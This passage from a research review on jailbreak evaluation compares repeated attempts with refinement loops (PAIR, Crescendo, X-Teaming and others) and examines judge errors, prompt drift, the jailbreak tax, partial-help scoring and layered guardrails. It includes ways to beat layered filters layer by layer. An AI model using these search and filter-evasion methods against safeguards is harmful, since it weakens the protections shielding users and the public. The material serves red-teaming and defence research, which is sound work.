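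On three commercial models, trying 500 variations of each prompt succeeded on 24% to 68% of text requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the original 500 times. With the temperature at 0, the answers hardly varied, so resending gained very little. Resending is therefore a weak control for a refinement loop, which also changes its prompts, and fresh rewrites are a fairer one.

When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already worked again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time. So whether a prompt works is partly luck, and this is also true of the winning prompt in a refinement loop.

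The success rate followed a regular pattern as N grew:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

The researchers fitted the constants a and b for each model. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). Curves fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but underestimated it for the models that were easiest to break.

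### Predicting success at larger budgets

This pattern, a power law, seems odd because the chance that all N attempts at a single request fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses this puzzle and notes the same pattern in repeated attempts at mathematics problems. One explanation is that p varies between requests. The easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so the average failure rate then depends on harder and harder ones.

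Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the success rate is then approximately

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The more requests have p near zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly extra attempts pay off. In practice, the researchers measure the success rate after n attempts per request, estimate α from the same data and extrapolate:

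ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) (n/N)ᵅ

If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 80%.

They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 cases and exactly right in the other, where the attack succeeded on every request.

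The simpler method fails because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that hasn't succeeded yet. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p = 0.005, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will.

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks better. With one attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker model. They overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 they led by 92.6% to 75.2%. A comparison of refinement and repetition at one attempt budget may therefore not hold at another.

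*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. On small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, rather than staying constant. Biroli's alternative model accounts for both the number of prompt variations and the number of answers sampled for each one. In this model, the first few answers to the same prompt help an attacker about as much as new variations do, but further answers add less and less.

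In Biroli's tests, which tried as many as 10,000 variations per request, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded under the stricter judging rule. If a request fails 10,000 times in a row, the chance that any one variation succeeds (p) is probably below 0.03%. Most of these tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so completely rewriting the prompt might work better on the same requests.

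### Google's comparison with equal budgets

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) directly compares refinement with fresh attempts. The paper is mainly about detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. An appendix describes the automated attacker the researchers used to test their detectors.

The attacker had up to ten turns per request. On each turn it could see its earlier attempts, whether each had passed the monitor, and whether each had jailbroken the model behind it. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed the monitor and the model's answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The second condition ruled out attempts that turned a harmful request into a harmless one.

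The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests. To estimate the success of repetition, they counted the runs that succeeded on the first turn. If M of the 20 did, the estimate for T independent first turns was

1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ

They calculated this separately for each request, which avoids the error of averaging p first. Repeating the first turn beat the adaptive attacker at every T above 1. The comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts but doesn't count the extra text the adaptive attacker has to read.

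Kramár and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs and prompts by trial and error, to rewrite the attacker's instructions. This raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still beat refinement. Unlike the first test, this one somewhat favours repetition, because AlphaEvolve had optimised the instructions for a single turn.

Estimating p from only 20 runs also biases the comparison in favour of refinement. Suppose the true p is 0.05. Ten independent attempts would then succeed 40% of the time. But in 36% of experiments, none of the 20 runs would succeed on the first turn, and the formula would give zero. Experiments with two or three successes would give estimates that are too high, but not by enough to make up for this, because the formula flattens out as p rises. The average estimate would be 34%. Repetition's true lead was therefore probably larger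 than Google measured.

A better estimate needs no new data. Researchers in code generation use a formula that gives the chance of finding at least one success in a random selection of T attempts from those already made:

1 − C(20 − M, T) / C(20, T)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, ten runs chosen at random have a 50% chance of including it, whereas Google's formula gives 40%. Feng and colleagues note that this method requires at least as many recorded attempts as the budget allows. Google's experiment meets that condition, with 20 runs and at most ten turns.

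The bias matters most for the one version in which refinement came out ahead. In that version, the attacker also received three randomly chosen attacks, successful and failed, from earlier turns of other runs. Kramár and colleagues call refinement's lead negligible, so it could easily disappear with an unbiased estimate.

This version also benefited from more queries than the comparison counted, because other runs had used queries to produce those examples. If the examples came from runs on the same request, as the description suggests, an attacker who received a successful one had little left to discover.

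The result covers one attacker set-up, one kind of harmful request and no more than ten turns. Kramár and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict PAIR's results, because Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with repeating its first step. But anyone who credits a loop's success to feedback now needs to show that feedback was the cause.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Menon and Cheng compared PAIR, with up to 20 iterations, to PAP, the persuasion method, which rewrote each request once. They tested both on three small open models. PAIR succeeded on 17% of requests against Vicuna, 31% against Mistral and 60% against Zephyr, compared with 16%, 25% and 61% for PAP.

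Here the unequal budgets favoured refinement, which had up to 20 times as many attempts but gained almost nothing from them. The two methods also produce different kinds of prompt, so PAP may have started from a better one. With about 100 requests per model, even the six-point gap on Mistral could be due to chance.

Menon and Cheng also propose a score that penalises extra queries. A success after K additional steps, out of a maximum of N, counts as

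1 − 0.2(K/N)²

and a failure counts as zero. PAIR's adjusted scores are all exactly 80% of its raw success rates, so the calculation must have charged every success for the full number of steps. The scores can't show whether PAIR's successes came early, as repetition would predict, or only after several rounds of feedback.

### What a shared limit does to multi-turn attacks

*MT-JailBench* addresses the budget problem for multi-turn attacks. It splits each attack into five parts: the judge, the overall strategy, the prompt writer, the refinement step that revises a failed prompt, and the flow control that determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. Researchers can then swap one part and keep the others fixed.

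The benchmark tested five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. They include Chain of Attack, which plans a series of prompts that move closer to the harmful goal, and Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates from harmless requests. Each attack was first allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, it was allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart after failing.

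| Attack | GPT-5, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-5, up to 10 exchanges | Average change over four targets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +0.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | −4.4 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | −20.3 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −23.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | −29.3 |

The attacks used different judges, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. Three of the five lost much of their success under the tighter limit. X-Teaming could no longer restart with another of ten strategies, and ActorBreaker could no longer switch between five starting points. Part of their published success therefore came from having many fresh starts. But the limit also reduced the number of refinements, so the test doesn't separate the effect of fresh starts from that of refinement.

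The next experiment replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 exchanges. The choice of prompt writer made the largest difference, while better refinement and flow control brought moderate gains. The experiment compared one refinement method with another and never removed refinement, so this ranking is not evidence that feedback matters little. The best prompt writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, also read the conversation before writing each new prompt, so they were already using feedback.

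Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs a planned variety of strategies. Crescendo's prompt writer used the same strategy in every run, with a high temperature to vary the prompts. X-Teaming's prompt writer took a new strategy from a prepared pool each time. Both had up to 15 runs and used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at a similar level.

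Random variation can therefore replace a planned pool of strategies, at least with a good prompt writer. This may be because the planned pool added little variety overall. By a measure of prompt similarity, X-Teaming's opening prompts differed more from run to run than Crescendo's, but the difference almost disappeared in the average over all turns. The conversations may have converged as they approached the same harmful goal. Both methods kept refinement, so this result compares ways of producing variety and isn't evidence against learning from feedback.

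### The case for refinement

Repetition draws from the same set of possible attempts every time, so it can do little when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to zero. At p = 0.0001, ten attempts succeed about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker needs roughly 6,900 for an even chance. A single informative refusal could help more than thousands of repeated attempts if it leads the attacker to a different approach.

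To put this in symbols, let pₜ be the probability that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The probability of success within T attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Simply trying again gives every attempt the same probability of success, p. Refinement does better if feedback raises that probability on later attempts, and worse if feedback misleads the attacker and lowers it.

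In the earlier example, repetition succeeds on only 9.6% of the hard requests within ten attempts. If the first refusal raised the chance of success on these requests from 1% to 10% for every later attempt, the attacker would succeed on about 62% of them, and the overall rate would rise from 54% to about 81%. Refinement could add almost nothing on the easy half, because repetition already succeeds on 99.4% of those requests.

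The value of refinement may therefore depend on how hard the requests are. Google's result combines all 100 requests, so refinement could have beaten retrying on a few of the hardest and still done worse overall. An attacker who wants one well-protected piece of information would care about the hard requests.

But p depends on the kind of prompt the attacker uses as well as on the request. A model that refuses 10,000 misspelled versions of a request might still answer an ordinary rewrite of it, and an attacker can switch methods without learning anything from a refusal.

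*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the largest gains for an adaptive attack. An attacker model rewrote harmful requests, read the target's refusals and wrote follow-ups in the same conversation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests within five turns, compared with 35% in one turn. The software also recorded which approaches worked and adjusted its own temperature.

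The budgets were five attempts and one, so some increase was almost certain. How much depends on the spread of p. If every request had p = 0.35, five independent attempts would reach

1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%

which is slightly higher than AutoAdv's result. If 35% of requests always worked and the rest never did, repetition would stay at 35%. With p = 0.6 for half the requests and 0.1 for the other half, it would reach about 70%.

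Since 86% is close to the upper limit, repetition alone could explain it only if the requests were almost equally difficult. That seems unlikely, so AutoAdv probably gained something beyond extra tries. The gain could have come from the feedback, the shared conversation or the record of earlier successes. Reddy and colleagues attribute it to the adaptive exchange, but didn't run five separate single-turn attempts to check.

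The strongest evidence for refinement at similar budgets comes from another experiment in *MT-JailBench*, which combined Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX. CrescendoX beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 target models. Its success rate was on average 15.6 points higher than that of Crescendo, which had the same prompt writer. It did worse on the two Claude models, with 24.5% against 30.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.2% against 21.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

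CrescendoX makes fuller use of feedback than Crescendo, which retries a turn only when the judge gives the reply the lowest score, usually for a refusal. CrescendoX moves to the next turn only when the score beats the best so far, and a language model critiques each failed prompt before revising it.

Both attacks were limited to five turns, three retries per turn and 20 exchanges, but they may not have used the same number of exchanges. If the target never refuses outright, Crescendo finishes after five exchanges, while CrescendoX can keep retrying until it has used all 20. CrescendoX's advantage may therefore come partly from extra attempts. A fairer control would restart Crescendo until it had used as many exchanges as CrescendoX.

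MAJIC also offers some support, because it outperformed a random order of the same rewrites, though it did much of its learning before the attack.

Feedback can also improve an attacker between requests. AlphaEvolve used the results of earlier attacks to raise Google's first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, and in *MT-JailBench* a better prompt writer mattered more than any other part of the attack. These improvements raise p, which also makes repetition more effective. An attacker could learn from many past requests to write better first prompts, then repeat only the first step on each new request.

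### An experiment to separate learning from extra attempts

A suitable design already exists in research on code repair, where a language model tries again after its program fails a test. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) allowed small models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks and varied what the models saw before each retry.

| What the model saw | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
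|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they started again without seeing their failed program. Showing models the test results had no detectable benefit over telling them only that the program had failed, at any model size. If the control had been no retries, the test results would have appeared to raise the smallest model's success rate by 12.2 points.

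Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for models that started over. Anchoring might also explain Google's result, and it would fit Chao and colleagues' observation that PAIR's attacker model got stuck repeating itself in long streams.

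These results may not fully apply to jailbreaking. Seeing a failed program hurt the models less as their first attempts improved, and at 7B the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Current attacker models are far more capable. A refusal also provides different information from a test result, which shows exactly which input the program failed on.

A jailbreak version would use the same requests, target, attacker model and judge throughout, with ten queries per request in each of four conditions:

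1. The attacker resends its first prompt.
2. The attacker model writes a fresh prompt each time, with no history.
3. The attacker model sees its failed prompts and learns only that they failed.
4. The attacker model sees its failed prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores.

If fresh prompts beat resending the same one, varied wording helps. If a bare notice of failure does worse than fresh prompts, seeing old attempts hurts the attacker model's results, as it did for Verma's smaller models. Any further gain from adding the replies and scores would be evidence that the attacker model learns from their content. Another condition could show it a reply to a different failed prompt, to test whether the gain depends on the relevant reply or just on a longer history.

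The experiment is practical to run. With 100 requests and 20 runs per condition, it needs at most 80,000 queries to the target. The standard error of the difference between two conditions would be at most about 1.6 percentage points for that set of requests, though results on other requests could vary more.

Conditions with the same number of queries can use different amounts of computation, so the researchers should report that too. In Verma's tests, diagnosing the fault before each retry took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting again. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step of optimising a prompt can take up to about 100 times as much computation as sampling one more answer. The most efficient attacks in that study sampled close to the maximum of 500 answers. Refinement might be better for an attacker whose account will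 be suspended after a few prompts, while trying again might be better for one who runs an open model and pays only for computing time.

Researchers should also report results for easy and hard requests separately, and sort the requests using attempts that don't count toward those results. Some requests that fail 20 times in a row are only unlucky, and would appear to improve on the next attempt whatever the attacker did. If researchers used the same attempts to sort requests and measure improvement, refinement could get credit for the change in luck.

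## How success is scored

An experiment that compares refinement with fresh attempts can produce tens of thousands of answers. People can't read them all, so another language model, called the judge, usually labels which ones are successes. The choice of judge can change which attack looks best, and the judge's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows.

### From a missing refusal to a useful answer

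The simplest judge searches a response for phrases from a list of refusals and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested this kind of judge on an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three small open models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% under a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The attack ranked first of eight under phrase matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. A manual review of 50 responses selected from one model found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

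*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticised earlier automated judges for treating any response without a refusal as a success. Its own judge measures both the model's willingness to answer and the usefulness of the answer. The formula is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is how specific the answer is and c is how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, so z runs from 0 to 1.

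Suppose the theatre's chatbot says that the culprit is someone the audience trusts from the start. A judge might rate this 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which gives z = 0.5. This graded score can show that the reply gave the visitor a little help, which a binary label of success or failure can't.

Neither rating requires the answer to be true. A judge without the script could give a perfect score to a chatbot that names the wrong person and invents a detailed, plausible motive. Judges of real jailbreaks often have nothing like the script to check against, because verifying dangerous instructions would require an expert or an experiment.

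Judges also can't be ranked simply from lax to strict. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* included a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. It scored the translation attack at 62.7% success, far higher than the Qwen3 judge did. But it found no successes for DeepInception, an attack based on nested fictional scenes, which the Qwen3 judge scored at 37.3%. No fixed correction could therefore convert one judge's results into the other's.

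### Cut-offs and length

Researchers usually turn a graded score into a success rate by choosing a cut-off. Under the StrongREJECT formula, an answer rated 2 out of 5 on both scales scores 0.25, which is enough to count as a successful jailbreak in the original M2S experiments. At a cut-off of 0.70, the two ratings must add up to at least 8, such as 4 and 4. The chatbot's hint about a trusted character would count as a success only at the lower cut-off.

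In Kim and colleagues' search for new M2S layouts, an early run succeeded in 17 of 26 trials (65.4%), apparently with a cut-off of 0.25. The main run used a cut-off of 0.70 and succeeded in 44.8% of trials. The higher cut-off probably explains much of the drop, but the runs were separate, and with only 26 trials the early run's success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Applying both cut-offs to the main run's 230 saved scores would isolate the cut-off's effect without new queries.

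The choice of cut-off can also change a study's conclusion. In the M2S experiments, converted prompts did about as well as the original conversations with a cut-off of 0.25, but they usually did worse when only perfect scores counted.

Longer answers tended to score higher in Kim and colleagues' main run. The correlation between length and score was 0.34 overall and between 0.41 and 0.58 within each of the five layouts. The overall correlation is lower partly because answer length varied widely between layouts. Answers to the code layout averaged 6,558 characters and answers to the bulleted list averaged 1,360, yet both layouts succeeded 52% of the time.

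This correlation doesn't prove that the judge rewards padding, because refusals are usually short and score zero, and complete instructions take more space than a vague summary. A better test is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether its score changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes such a test for general answer quality, using 500 questions and a scale from 1 to 10. Padding raised the average score by 0.18 with Llama 2 as the judge and 0.21 with Vicuna, but lowered it by 0.28 with Qwen3-8B. These effects were small and differed in direction, so researchers would need to test their own judge on harmful answers before correcting for length.

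### How false successes add up

Suppose a judge wrongly passes a fraction f of harmless responses, and an attack gets T harmless responses to one request. If the errors are independent and f stays the same, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

| Attempts per request | f = 0.1% | f = 0.5% | f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.6% |
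| 90 | 8.6% | 36.3% | 83.8% |

A judge with a 2% error rate can report many false successes when an attacker makes repeated attempts. If the theatre's visitor made 50 attempts for each of twenty plays and the chatbot never named a culprit, this judge would report at least one success for about 13 of the plays.

The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the chatbot gives the same refusal every time, the judge will probably give the same verdict every time, and repeated attempts will add few false successes. Some requests may also lead to more errors than others. In that case, using the average f in the formula overstates the chance of a false success, just as using an average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. With a refinement loop, the formula can instead understate that chance, because f rises if the loop moves towards answers that the judge misclassifies.

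False successes can outnumber real ones on a well-defended model. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing harmful help, and the judge marks all of those answers as successes, along with 2% of the rest. Of every thousand attempts, about 5 are real successes and 20 are false ones, so only about a fifth of the prompts marked successful actually worked. A tester who then tried those prompts on other models might conclude that jailbreaks rarely transfer, even though most of the prompts never worked on the original model.

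People can correct many of these errors by reading only the answers that the judge passed, which in the theatre example means about 20 answers instead of 1,000. Hughes and colleagues did this for Best-of-N jailbreaking. But if the attack stops at its first apparent success, a false success prevents the remaining attempts at that request. The software should therefore resume the search after a reviewer rejects an answer. Otherwise, the corrected success rate will be too low.

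### When the judge also guides the search

In a refinement loop, the judge's score often determines which prompts the software keeps. If the same judge also gives the final score, the loop can improve its result by keeping prompts that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

A shared judge can make refinement look better than trying again even if both attackers get the same amount of harmful help. Suppose the judge at the theatre passes any reply that confidently accuses a character. The visitor's software finds that asking for a dramatic courtroom speech raises the score, and keeps refining that approach. The chatbot accuses a different character each time, usually the wrong one, and the measured success rate climbs although the visitor has learned nothing. Independent repetition can benefit from the same mistake only by luck, because it doesn't use the judge's scores to choose prompts.

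Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to select the layouts and to score them. Their evolved layouts still scored no higher than the handmade ones, so any bias from using the same judge for both was too small to produce a visible gain.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* has a similar overlap, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the prompts for PAP, the persuasion attack, and served as the StrongREJECT-style judge. PAP ranked first under that judge, at 52.7%, but succeeded only 6.7% of the time according to the trained classifier. Qwen3 may have scored answers to its own prompts too highly, or the classifier may have missed harmful answers in PAP's style. Without human labels for the individual answers, the study can't show which judge was right. A shared model doesn't always inflate the final score, though. Qwen3 also guided PAIR's search, but PAIR scored only 20.7% under the Qwen3 judge, compared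 with 46.0% under the classifier.

The study recommends using a separate judge for the final evaluation. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) went further and hid the judges' scores from the attacker model, which saw only the target's replies. This makes it harder for the attacker to learn how the judges score, but it also removes information that a real attacker with a private judge would have. With a separate final judge, the attacker can still see the first judge's scores, but the two judges need to differ enough to make different mistakes.

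### Asking three judges

*MT-JailBench* measured how far its results depended on each attack's own judge. It used two yes-or-no judges, adapted from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and a judge with a five-point scale. An attack counted as a success only if all three agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o with up to 50 exchanges:

| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
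| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Foot-in-the-Door fell from third place to last, while Crescendo rose from fourth to second. The two attacks with yes-or-no judges lost the most, and the pattern was the same on the other three targets. A lax judge may also explain why Foot-in-the-Door lost so little when the benchmark cut its budget, since an attack that is judged successful early doesn't need many exchanges.

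The 17.6% is probably too low an estimate of what Foot-in-the-Door can do. If an attack stops as soon as its own judge reports a success, the other judges never score what it would have produced with its remaining exchanges. A fairer test would let the attack continue until all three judges agreed that it had succeeded or it had used all its exchanges.

Requiring agreement also has a cost. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each passes 2% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones. The table compares a single judge with two ways of combining three:

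| Rule | Harmless answer passed | At least one false success in 50 attempts | Harmful answer caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2% | 64% | 90% |
| At least two of three | 0.12% | 6% | 97% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 0.04% | 73% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote beats a single judge on both counts, while requiring unanimity misses more than a quarter of the harmful answers. Real judges make some of the same errors, so the gains would be smaller. If all three models mistake confident nonsense for expertise, for example, voting won't correct the error.

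Owiredu-Ashley had three models rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted it as a jailbreak if at least two of them gave it a 4 or higher. The ratings differed mostly on whether an answer was a flat refusal or a softer one, which doesn't affect the success rate. All three models rated each of the four jailbreaks 4 or higher, but the experiment had only 15 conversations, so there were few serious cases on which the ratings could have differed.

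The study also raises the concern that a judge with its own safety training might give harmful answers low scores, or refuse to assess them closely. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't fix that, because they would all err in the same direction.

### When the request changes along the way

Rewriting a prompt can remove the original harmful request, a problem known as drift. The theatre's visitor wants the culprit's name, but after several rewrites she is asking which characters had reasons to dislike the victim. The chatbot answers in full detail. A judge given only the latest prompt and the reply would count this as a success.

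Showing the judge the original request helps, and TAP tries to catch the problem earlier by deleting off-topic prompts before sending them. But a judge may still score a detailed answer on a related subject too highly, especially if the judge lacks information about what a fully harmful answer would contain.

Kramár and colleagues gave their judge an example answer, which Gemini without safety training had produced in response to the original, unaltered request. To succeed, an attack had to produce something at least as harmful. In the theatre example, an unrestricted copy of the chatbot would answer the original question with the gardener's name, so the list of characters with grudges would clearly fall short. The comparison also rules out answers that are on topic but vague or wrong, provided the judge can tell them apart from the example.

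The method still relies on a model to make the comparison, and a poor example answer would make it easier for an attack to count as successful. It also suits developers better than outside testers, because Google doesn't release that version of Gemini. Outsiders could use an open model with its refusals removed, but a weaker model would set a lower standard.

Drift can also make a target look safer than it is. In Owiredu-Ashley's early tests, which ran for up to 30 turns, the attacker model began to drift from its goal after about 15. By the end it was thanking the target for its insights. A judge would correctly score those exchanges as harmless, but they don't show how the target would respond to an attacker that kept trying. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to adopt the target's tone. Researchers who report a low success rate after many turns need to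 check that the later turns still contained attacks.

### The jailbreak tax

Even when a prompt stays on topic, a jailbroken model may give worse answers than it otherwise would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as maths and biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. If A is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and J its accuracy with one, the tax is

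(A − J) / A

All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals to answer maths questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have scored all eight as complete successes.

The size of the tax depended heavily on the method. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results, reporting almost no loss from many-shot jailbreaking and a loss of more than 90% from PAIR and TAP. Drift may explain much of the loss from PAIR and TAP, because both ask an attacker model to rewrite the question, and changing one number in a maths problem changes the answer. The same rewriting might do less damage to a request for general instructions, so the figure may overstate the loss for other kinds of harm.

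Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller loss of accuracy in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology and science benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with its maximum amount of thinking. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The stronger models could decode it and still answer the question.

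Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between accuracy lost and tokens added was 0.69, which suggests that an attacker who stacks disguises gets worse answers. Losses were also larger on harder reasoning, averaging 21.8% across models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training.

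These results leave open whether refinement loops still make answers worse. All 28 jailbreaks use fixed templates or added text, and none has a language model rewrite the question as PAIR and TAP do. The closest to a loop is an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's classifiers. It lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and the texts that worked best against the classifier lowered it no more than the others. An attacker can therefore refine a prompt at length without hurting the answer much, at least if the question itself stays intact.

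Two features of the experiment make the loss look smaller. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. They also used multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on questions with four options, the tax is 33%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has lost 20 of the 35 points it scored above that level, or 57%.

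### Counting partial help

The checks so far mostly guard against judges that are too generous, but a judge can also be too strict. *MT-JailBench* points out that a model may give the attacker useful information before refusing the final request. A strict yes-or-no judge would count that as a failed attack.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to measure this partial help. They sent 3,312 single-turn test prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a model sort the answers into four levels. Each level counts for a fraction of a full success:

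| Level | Weight | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 0 | 28.7% |
| Refusal with some specific details | 1/3 | about 7% |
| Most of the requested information | 2/3 | 41.7% |
| Full compliance | 1 | 22.6% |

The attack success rate is 22.6% when only full compliance counts, while the weighted average is 52.7%. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the usual measure understates the models' vulnerability by a factor of 2.3.

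Almost all the difference comes from the third level, which adds about 28 points, while refusals that leaked a few details add only about two. A yes-or-no judge that also accepted answers with most of the requested information would have given 64.3%, higher than the weighted figure. The result therefore mainly shows the risk of counting only full compliance as success, and is weaker evidence against yes-or-no judges in general.

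The weights also assume that each step between levels matters equally. Three refusals that each leak a hint count as much as one complete set of instructions, even if the hints are useless together. A weighted rate of 50% could mean either that half the answers complied fully or that every answer gave a moderate amount of help. Publishing the share of answers at each level, as in the table, avoids both problems.

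Some of the partial help may not have been harmful. The judge was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it could not directly check whether an answer had drifted from that request. Its labels matched manual labels on 91 of 100 answers, which is reassuring only if the people who labelled them checked for drift.

Repeated attempts affect severity too. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model ten times each. The severity level was the same in all ten runs for 48.9% of the combinations and varied by one level for another 43.0%. The researchers regard both groups as stable enough to test once. But one level can be the difference between getting most of the requested information and getting all of it, and an attacker who makes ten attempts can keep the best answer.

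Scoring each answer separately can also miss help that accumulates across answers. Even a four-level judge could rate every answer in a decomposition attack as harmless. The judge has to score the combined result to measure whether such an attack succeeded.

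## Guardrails with several layers or a memory

Many of the experiments described so far attacked a model without separate filters. Companies that offer a model to the public usually add filters, so a harmful request has to get past an input filter, then the model's refusal training, then an output filter.

Let a be the probability that the input filter passes a harmful prompt, m the probability that the model complies, and o the probability that the output filter passes the answer. If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

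a × m × o

With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, one attempt in a thousand gets through. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese stacked so that the holes don't line up.

### When the holes line up

The same prompts often get past several layers. Suppose 10% of harmful prompts are so well disguised that each layer misses them 80% of the time, while each layer misses the other 90% only 2.2% of the time. Every layer still has an overall failure rate of about 10%, but the probability that all three fail is

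0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.022³ ≈ 5.1%

That is about fifty times what the product rule predicts. Layers are more likely to fail together if the developer trained them on the same examples or built them from the same model. A refinement loop makes this worse because it searches for prompts that get past every layer.

The product rule also assumes that the attacker has to get past all the layers at once. With three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks, blind guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average. If each blocked attempt reveals which layer blocked it, and the attacker can keep what worked on one layer while changing the rest, the average falls to about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. Real attacks are harder than that, since a change that gets past one layer can undo what worked on another. But some services, including Microsoft's, do reveal which layer blocked an attempt.

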